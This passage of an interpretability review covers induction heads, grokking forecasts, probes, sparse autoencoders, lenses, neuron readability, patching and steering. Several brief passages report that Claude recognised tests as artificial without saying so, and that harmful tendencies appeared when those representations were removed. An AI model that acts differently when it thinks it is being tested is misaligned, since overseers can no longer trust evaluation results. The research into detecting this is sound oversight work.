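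This difference provides a test that uses only the logits. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between a and b in the Pizza network but not in the Clock network. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Another test used gradients, because a network that only averages its inputs must respond in the same way to a small change in either one. The responses to the two inputs had a similarity of 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

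Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. As attention became stronger, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher strength. Every run they plotted had perfect validation accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish the two algorithms. Finding circles in the embeddings would not distinguish them either, since both algorithms use circles. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and the researchers did not work out in detail what the others do.

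The two algorithms differ less when described more abstractly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of identifying a number from its remainders. But someone who wanted to predict which sums a damaged network would get wrong would still need to know which of the two algorithms it used.

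### Induction heads and a bump in the loss

Researchers have also traced a bend in the loss curves of language models to a mechanism, though less completely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They were interested in in-context learning, by which they meant a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. Their score for it is

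loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from the additional text. Early in training, the score was between 0 and −0.15. In a narrow window, from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, it fell to about −0.4 and then stayed there. At −0.4, the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability that it gives the 50th.

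Induction heads, which continue the pattern A B … A with B, formed in the same window. In small models, researchers have worked out how two heads in different layers continue the pattern together. A previous-token head in the earlier layer adds to each position information about the token before it, so the position of B carries the information "A came before". When A appears again, the induction head in the later layer attends to that position and raises the probability of B. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that the model has never seen together.

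The only bump in the loss curve was a small one in this window, where the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. During the bump, models became better at completing the name "Dursley" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, where it had already appeared several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until that point in the text. Induction heads would produce both changes. Models with only one layer, which cannot combine two heads in this way, had no bump and never developed much in-context learning.

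Olsson and colleagues did not consider this coincidence sufficient evidence that induction heads improve in-context learning. They had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, so two separate changes could easily appear to happen at once. The changes could also have had a common cause. For instance, the models might have just learned to combine information across layers, which would allow induction heads to form along with many other mechanisms that improve in-context learning.

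### Moving the transition

To test the connection, they changed the design of the model so that induction heads would be easier to form. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, and normally an earlier layer has to put it there. In the "smeared key" design, each head can mix the two keys itself:

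new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns the share s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. One layer is now enough for an induction head.

Smeared keys let one-layer models develop in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models had not done, and led models with more layers to develop it earlier. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, because the researchers changed one supposed cause and the effect changed with it. If in-context learning had depended on a general ability to combine layers, smeared keys should not have helped a one-layer model. The experiment also examines how the ability develops during training. As Barez and colleagues explain, removing an induction head from a finished model can show that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to appear.

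Smeared keys might also help other mechanisms that use the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues therefore conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, and they allow that large models may use others. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLP layers eliminated almost all in-context learning, but the researchers did not run this test on their largest models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that ordinary training produced 12 strong induction heads out of 128, while a modified training method produced only one. With the modified method, more abstract kinds of in-context learning still developed, but without the abrupt transition. According to Barez and colleagues, some induction heads later change function, so an explanation of one checkpoint may be out of date at the next.

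Another way to test the connection is to copy a mechanism from a later checkpoint into an earlier one. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did this with Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. They found the first checkpoint at which a model could complete a repeated sequence, then ran the checkpoint just before it with some of its heads given the later checkpoint's attention patterns. Changing the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the difference in performance. The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed except the right attention patterns. However, the researchers chose these heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the transfer may be less successful on new prompts.

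They also trained a small transformer to turn one string of 16 bits into another, with each output bit depending on three of the input bits. The average loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when the network learned which inputs mattered for a particular output bit. In one case, they identified two attention heads that began focusing on those inputs at the time of the drop. When they pushed the network's attention towards the correct inputs from the start, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

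### Other curves drawn from the inside

Barez and colleagues describe a related experiment by Chen and colleagues on models that, like BERT, learn to fill in missing words. During a sharp drop in the loss, some attention heads began to follow grammatical relations between words. Accuracy on a grammar test improved only afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this kind of attention during training, the improvement came later. As with smeared keys, the delay is evidence that the internal change contributed to the ability rather than merely preceding it.

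These studies all began with a particular mechanism. The local learning coefficient, λ, can reveal a change without any guess about what has changed. It describes how much freedom the parameters have near a low point θ* of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby region where the loss is at most ε above its value at θ*. As ε becomes very small,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. Consider a network with two parameters, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x², y can take any value without affecting it. The region is a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. A low λ means that many changes to the parameters hardly matter, so researchers use it as a measure of how complex the network effectively is.

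For real networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near the current ones. Barez and colleagues report that its curve often bends when known structures form in transformers. Wang and colleagues calculated λ separately for each attention head in a two-layer model. Heads of the same type had similar curves, which helped the team find a previously unknown circuit for common groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. But for a whole network, λ is a single number, and a bend in its curve doesn't identify a mechanism. Calculating λ for individual heads takes a lot of computation, and researchers have so far done this only in toy models.

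Persona vectors allow monitoring of a particular trait during fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait such as flattery, malice or a tendency to make things up. Researchers typically find such a direction v by subtracting the average activations on text without the trait from the average on text with it. They can then calculate

⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖

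at each checkpoint, where h is the model's average activation on a fixed set of prompts, and plot the result as a curve. According to Barez and colleagues, movement along the vector correlates strongly with changes in the model's personality during fine-tuning. Steering the model's activations along the vector during fine-tuning also limits how much of the trait it acquires. Researchers can even apply the vector to training examples beforehand, to find those likely to induce the trait. A rising curve would warn an engineer about malice before users encountered it, but it would not explain how the model produces a malicious answer.

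### Warnings before the event

If mechanisms form before the abilities they support, engineers might use the mechanisms as an early warning of those abilities. But Nanda and colleagues said they could not predict when grokking would occur. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warning is still retrospective, because researchers usually analyse a finished mechanism and then look for signs of it in old checkpoints.

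*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps before grokking, roughly half of the training budget. The warning comes from spectral entropy, which is high when activity is spread evenly over many directions and low when a few dominate. The researchers fitted their formula for predicting the time left before grokking to ten runs that had all grokked, so they could not tell how often it would give a false alarm. The formula explained only about half of the variation in the remaining time. They also counted the warning from the first step at which the prediction was less than 20% wrong, which can be identified only after the network has generalised.

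Other predictions use only information available before training. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives when grokking occurs from quantities such as the starting weights, the signal strength in the data and the weight decay. Its experiments match the formula, but in a setting simple enough for such a proof. For language models, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examines how batch size, text length and repetition affect when induction heads appear. A formula based on such settings predicts the same time for every run that shares them.

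Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the differences between such runs. Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. The models learned to copy repeated sequences at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe set an alarm to go off when a previous-token head reached a certain strength. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977), typically 975 steps earlier. An alarm based on the best training-loss threshold ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

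Howe then finalized the rule before training new models. The rule predicted that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction held for all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetition, and for nine of ten runs on a new language. Howe also trained models that could not learn to copy, either because their data had no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none of them set off the alarm.

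The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. The alarm now went off for all ten models that could not learn to copy. These false alarms disappeared when the rule required an early improvement in copying as well as the previous-token head. Halving the learning rate also more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability to copy, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one. The new rule predicted copying at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 would predict copying between steps 5,550 and 6,800. It was correct in all five runs at a learning rate that Howe had not used before.

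These are real forecasts, since Howe recorded each rule before the runs that tested it. But the record is in Howe's own repository, and the experiments cover one ability in small models. Howe had less success forecasting grokking. One signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning but produced false alarms in a confirmation test. In another set of runs, some networks had the right internal structure but never generalised, and no method could distinguish them from networks that did while keeping false alarms to 5% or less.

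Dong found a similar relation in public models (*The Kinetics of Training*, 2026). Dong used five Pythia models to estimate a constant linking when the previous-token head forms to when induction heads form, then applied it unchanged to six others. All six predictions were within 25% of the actual time, with a median error of 5%. The models had already finished training, so this tests whether the relation holds in new cases but doesn't forecast a future event.

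Dong presents this result as a counterexample to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), whose theory implies that heads with standard attention form abruptly. In the paper's calculations, a simple network's best attention pattern switches from an even spread to copying when the amount of training data passes a threshold. But Lavie and Fischer's team analysed the previous-token head, which Howe and Dong use as the warning. Researchers may be able to predict induction heads once that head has formed, even if they can't predict the formation of the previous-token head itself.

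Dong also trained models on plain text for different lengths of time before adding the data needed for a new ability. The longer the delay, the longer the models took to learn the ability, and past a certain delay they never learned it. The ordinary loss curve would not reveal this danger, because validation loss fell smoothly throughout. Resetting the weights that determine where the heads attend restored the ability to learn in all six models tested, while resetting the weights that determine what information the heads pass on helped in none of six.

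The order in which models learn skills may allow a broader kind of forecast. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills appeared in a fairly consistent order in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Similarities between the models' internal representations of tasks also helped predict the learning curves of held-out tasks. Engineers could use such an order to check whether a training run is ahead of or behind schedule.

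Howe's method requires much more specific knowledge, because someone must already know which internal part forms before the ability, and nobody knows this for most dangerous abilities. Developers of the largest models also usually train only one at full size, so they can't directly measure false alarms, which would require comparable runs in which the ability cannot form. Barez and colleagues outline a system that would monitor an internal measure during training, intervene if the measure left an agreed range, and test whether the intervention had worked. Researchers have demonstrated separate steps of this process, but nobody has published a complete system at scale.

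## Reading a network's internals without changing them

Howe already knew which attention head to watch. Researchers who don't know where to look use general methods that turn gradients or activations into a picture, a label or a list of words. An engineer can apply these methods to one input after another without changing the network or planning an experiment. But several of them also produce plausible results for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Their results therefore mean little without a control, a comparison case in which a sound method should find nothing.

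### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map measures how sensitive an output score y, such as the sonar network's score for "cylinder", is to each part xᵢ of the input:

Sᵢ = |∂y/∂xᵢ|

Backpropagation, which calculates the slopes used in training, can also calculate how steeply the network's score changes with each input. This gives sixty slopes for an echo split into sixty frequency bands, or one per pixel for a grey photo. If the slope for one frequency band is 0.5, raising the energy in that band by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005.

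A slope describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose that y equals the energy x in some band, up to a ceiling of 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the map shows the band as irrelevant, even though y would fall from 1 to 0 if x dropped to 0.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a control for these maps. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random ones and drew the maps again. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change completely. The plain gradient map did change, but some more elaborate methods produced nearly the same picture, which outlined the object much as a simple edge detector would. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical methods, lists further problems. Small changes to an image can alter the map drastically, and experimenters can construct images for which the map changes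 while the output stays the same, so the output does not determine the map.

### Probes

To find out what information a layer holds, researchers train a probe on its activations. For a property that is either present or absent, a linear probe calculates

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If w·h + b is 2, the probe gives the property a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts only w and b, not the network's parameters. Accuracy on held-out examples measures how well a simple weighted sum recovers the property. Barez and colleagues mention probes for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. They also mention work by Dalvi and colleagues that used the probe's weights to pick out individual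 neurons.

The difficulty is that a probe also learns. If the activations identify each word, a flexible probe can memorise which words are nouns, even if the network does not group nouns together in any way. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The experimenter gives every word a random label and keeps it the same throughout, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 1. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can get them right only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang's measure is

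selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 95% accuracy, but the first gets 90% of the random labels right and the second gets 65%. Their selectivities are 5 and 30 points. The second probe gives better evidence that the activations themselves sort words by part of speech.

Even when a probe's selectivity is high, the information it finds may not come from training. Random weights usually give different words different activations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which probes recovered linguistic information from randomised networks with high accuracy. An experimenter can check for this by training the same probe on a randomised copy of the network.

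### A property can be readable and unused

Even a probe that passes both controls may have found something that plays no part in the output. Suppose that a small network receives the strength s of an echo and its angle a. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = s + a
h₂ = s − a
y = h₁ + h₂ = 2s

Both hidden units respond to the angle, and a linear probe can recover it exactly as (h₁ − h₂)/2, but the angle cancels in the output. For an echo of strength 3, an angle of 1 gives activations of 4 and 2, an angle of 2 gives 5 and 1, and the output is 6 in both cases.

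A better probe would not help here, because the activations do contain the angle. To test whether the output depends on it, an experimenter would have to change the activations. Adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ raises the probe's reading by 1 and leaves the output at 6. Unused information could easily occur in a transformer's residual stream too, where information about a token can stay after the last layer that needs it.

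### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a second, small network that takes in the activations h of the model under study and tries to rebuild them from a few ingredients:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)
ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f usually has many more entries than h, and each entry is the strength of one feature. The columns of the matrix W_d are the features' directions in activation space, so ĥ is a weighted sum of directions. Training minimises

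L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features or using them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose that h is (3, 4) and λ is 0.1. Two features that point along the axes can rebuild h exactly with strengths 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.7. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild it exactly, with a strength of 5 and a loss of 0.5. If activations in this direction are common, training will tend to produce a feature for that direction.

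Researchers then collect the texts on which a feature is strongest and write a label for it, or have a language model write one. In 2023, a team at Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. By the middle of 2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters. The method produces a proposed list of the recurring ingredients of a model's activations, but it does not show how the model calculates or uses them. The survey also lists duplicated features and features that change with the random seed as failures of the method.

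The control is again a network with random weights. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised transformers and found features that seemed just as interpretable as those from trained models. One possible reason is that text is itself sparse, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words. Random layers may largely preserve this sparsity, or even add to it, so a feature that responds to one particular word could appear without any training. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but the usual summary scores for an autoencoder often cannot show whether it has found them. These scores are averages, such as the average error in the reconstructed activations, and have the same weakness as an accuracy figure for the model itself.

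### Lenses

A lens translates an activation into the model's own vocabulary. At the end of a transformer, a matrix W_U turns the residual stream into a score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies these last steps to the stream at an earlier layer, ℓ:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is roughly what the model would predict if its remaining layers did nothing. It assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the last one, which often fails in early layers.

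Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and at the final layer the first counts towards "dog" and the second towards "cat". At layer 10 the model stores "dog" in the second number, and later layers swap the two. If the activation at layer 10 were (0, 3), the logit lens would wrongly give "cat".

The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, corrects for this. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it contains the effect of a small change in each number of the stream at layer ℓ and position t on each number of the final stream, at the same position or a later one, t′. The method averages this table over positions and over a thousand prompts:

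J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

It then reads the activation as

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the example, J would be the matrix that swaps the two numbers, so it turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) and the reading becomes "dog". The slopes for a single prompt also reflect how the model is using a concept in that prompt, which is why they are averaged. The average shows which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts.

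The readings can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five while introspecting deeply, it only counted, but the lens gave "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, the lens gave words that described a bug in some code or an attempt to plant instructions in search results. The lens covers only concepts that have a single-token name, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. There are also more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the same activation can be split into words in many ways.

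The results changed little when the researchers varied how they calculated the average, but this does not rule out a misreading. Softmax ranks the whole vocabulary for any activation, even a random one, so there is always a top word. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 60 layers gives 1,200 top words, and a reader can easily pick out the few that fit a preferred explanation. In a stricter test, researchers would choose the expected word in advance and compare how often it appears on prompts where the concept is present and on matched prompts where it is absent.

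A correct reading may also apply to only some of the model's behaviour. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to the method, describes an intervention on a model's representation of the fact that a text was in Spanish. The intervention disrupted the model's ability to report this fact and reason with it, but left its automatic processing of Spanish intact. The model seems to have used the fact through two pathways, only one of which the lens had detected.

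### Putting activations into sentences

Other systems describe activations in whole sentences. Barez and colleagues cover Patchscopes, which uses the language model itself to explain its intermediate activations, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to explain activations. According to Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026), Anthropic published another technique of this kind in May 2026, and its descriptions showed that Claude sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

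A user can ask these systems what an activation contains without first choosing a property or vocabulary. But the descriptions usually come from a language model, which may write something plausible from its general knowledge of similar texts rather than from the activation. Researchers can test for this by giving the describing model an activation from an unrelated prompt, an activation from a randomised model, or the prompt with no activation. If the descriptions are just as convincing or accurate, the activation has contributed little to them.

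### The dead salmon

These controls have a common statistical basis. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

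*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a BERT model that has random weights. The model processed 300 film reviews, and some patterns of activity in several layers correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe also did better than guessing. With 240 patterns and a 5% chance of a false positive on each, about 12 will pass by luck alone. Lowering that chance to 0.05/240, or about 0.0002, removes most such results.

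That correction would not remove the probe's success, because the words of a review do carry information about sentiment and random layers preserve some of it. The paper therefore recommends comparing the result with those from randomised networks. Suppose that an experimenter analyses m randomised copies in the same way and k of them score at least as high as the trained network. A simple estimate of the probability of such a score without training is

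(k + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 random copies matches the trained network, the p-value is 0.01. The comparison also shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from training. If a probe gets 80% on the trained network and 76% on the random copies, training accounts for about 4 points, not the full 30 points above guessing. In the paper's test, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries by probes and made many other effects much smaller.

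If a probe does equally well after the experimenter randomises every layer above the embedding, the information it reads was probably already in the embedding. A partly trained checkpoint can show whether a feature existed before the ability it supposedly supports.

According to the paper, passing such tests is a low bar. A more serious problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same readings equally well. Another is that researchers may measure one thing and claim another, as when they treat a probe's success as evidence that the network uses a property. The paper proposes treating every explanation as a simplified model of the network. Researchers would state beforehand which questions the simplified model should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, and would then report their uncertainty. For the network with two hidden units, whether the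 angle is present and whether it affects the output would be separate questions, and the probe tests only the first.

### How readable are single neurons?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and lenses to look for directions in activation space. They can instead study the neurons, the hidden units of the MLP blocks, one at a time. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length. But other neurons, called polysemantic, responded to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

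In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic offered an explanation called superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, as long as few of them occur together. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the directions are

(0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, adds the products and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, its result is 1, and the results for the other two are −0.5, which become 0, so the features are not confused. If the first two are present together, the result for each is only 0.5. When each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, such overlaps affect only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them. The drawback is that the second neuron responds to all three features,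 so its activation alone cannot identify any of them. This account was the main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. The network with h₁ = s + a and h₂ = s − a has only two features for its two units, but both units respond to strength and angle because the features do not line up with the units.

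In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped produce by studying an image network called InceptionV1. One well-known circuit seemed to hide a car feature among unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but on re-examination no later neuron read that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata judged that 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

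Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models develop by "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. A preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron as having two poles, its positive and negative activations. About 90% of poles had one main job, and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how one counts weak activations and what counts as a single job.

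*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that, in this image network, sparse autoencoders found curve detectors for angles that the known neurons didn't cover, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. In language models, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*).

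*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, offers more systematic tests. It examines a model that sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This test is fairly easy, since almost any hint about the topic would help separate passages that strongly activate a neuron from random ones. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that a simulation could repair.

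These results come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, down from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but a larger number:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
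| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The companion study also left untouched one expert that handles every token. When that expert is counted, the study's method kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Neither study establishes whether each neuron has a single function, because a neuron can be inactive most of the time and still respond to unrelated things when it fires.

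In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron missed this connection. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, though most of them represented something related to it.

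Both sides may be partly right, because superposition could occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because features that overlapped everywhere would interfere too much. If so, researchers may be able to read the neurons one by one but still need a lens or an autoencoder to read the stream.

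Several researchers think the essay promises too much. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, who led the study of grokking in modular addition, finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His estimate does not directly contradict Cammarata's figure of 90%, which counts neurons with a describable job. Describing each part can leave the computation as a whole unexplained. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, a list of their labels explains the output no better than the full list of multiplications explains a decision about a sonar echo. Cammarata accepts that how much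 combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### When a reading is one more measurement

A probe can be used for either monitoring or interpretability. Suppose that engineers train a probe for the angle of an echo and plot its accuracy at every checkpoint. The plot is a training curve measured from inside the network, so it is a form of monitoring. A probe that sets off an alarm on live inputs is also a form of monitoring, even if nobody knows why the activations contain what it detects. If the echo probe does much better on the trained network than on randomised copies, and does badly on control tasks, its results support a claim about what the network has learned. This is interpretability in the broad sense, but it does not explain any individual decision.

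Saliency maps come closer to such a reason but leave out the steps between input and output, which a lens's readings can suggest. In some tests of Claude's behaviour, the Jacobian lens gave "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* could connect this recognition to the model's good conduct only through a further experiment, in which harmful tendencies sometimes appeared after those representations were removed.

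## Changing a network's internals to test an explanation

Changing an activation partway through a run can show whether the output depends on the information that a probe or lens has found there. The value the researcher inserts affects what the test reveals about the network's ordinary behaviour.

### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation removes a part's contribution, most simply by setting its activation to zero. But the part may never normally produce a zero. Suppose a hidden unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, and the weights in later layers are tuned to a typical value of 5. Setting the unit to 0 could disturb the output for every input, even if the variation between 4 and 6 made no difference to the output. Mean ablation sets the unit to its average, 5, and so removes only the information in that variation.

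When researchers replace an activation with its average, the inputs they average over determine what information they remove. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how a language model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They averaged activations over sentences of the same form with three different names. Averaging over the original kind of sentence would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the model needs for the task.

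Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that the same part produced on another input. In one version, the researcher starts with a clean prompt, here the sentence above, and a corrupted prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence ending in "Mary gave a drink to". The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again with one activation copied from the clean run, and measures how far the output moves towards the clean result:

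score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose that the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If it is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.2 after the patch, the score is

(2.2 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

The score also depends on the measure. A logit difference of 3.0 means that the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", and one of 2.2 means about 9 times. If the researcher measured the probability of "Mary" as a share of the two names' total, the values would be 0.95, 0.27 and 0.90, and the score would be 0.92 instead of 0.8. The scores of different parts need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the part contributes 80% of the effect.

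### Necessary and sufficient parts

If an output switches on when either of two units is on, restoring one unit in a corrupted run with both off restores the output, but ablating one in a clean run with both on has no effect. Each unit is sufficient for the output, but neither is necessary. If the output needs both units, restoring one does nothing and ablating one turns the output off, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Ablating single units would therefore, if used alone, miss both units in the first network, and restoring single units alone would miss both in the second.

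Whether a component is sufficient or necessary depends on the state of the rest of the network. A unit is sufficient if restoring its original activation recovers the original answer while the rest of the network runs on the corrupted prompt. A circuit is sufficient if the network can still do the task after the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, and necessary if the network fails at the task after the researcher ablates the circuit itself.

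### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to an activation:

h′ = h + c·v

The direction may come from a sparse autoencoder or from the difference between two sets of prompts, and c sets the strength. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses steering to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, writes rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then steered towards "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the next line ended in the chosen word.

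In the original couplet, the researchers also tried steering at other positions, but it had an effect only at the line break. If steering had worked everywhere, the direction might simply have made a word more likely wherever it was added. The failures at other positions are therefore part of the evidence that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance.

Steering can require unnaturally strong activations. To make Claude give synonyms instead of antonyms, the researchers had to raise the synonym features to about four times their normal activation, and they used six times in the main experiment. Such activations may differ from any that the model produces by itself. Steering also works better with some features than with others. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering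 it will change behaviour.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching to test a whole proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where people use a few large-scale variables to describe many small ones. Such a description can be a "just-so" story unrelated to the network's internals. To avoid this, researchers match groups of activations to the algorithm's variables, make the same change in both and compare the results.

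Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. For 1 + 2 + 4, S is 3, and for 5 + 3 + 1, S is 8. To test the hypothesis, a researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 4 but replaces the activations that supposedly hold S with those from 5 + 3 + 1. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 8 + 4 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network gives the same output as the hypothesized algorithm would after the same swap.

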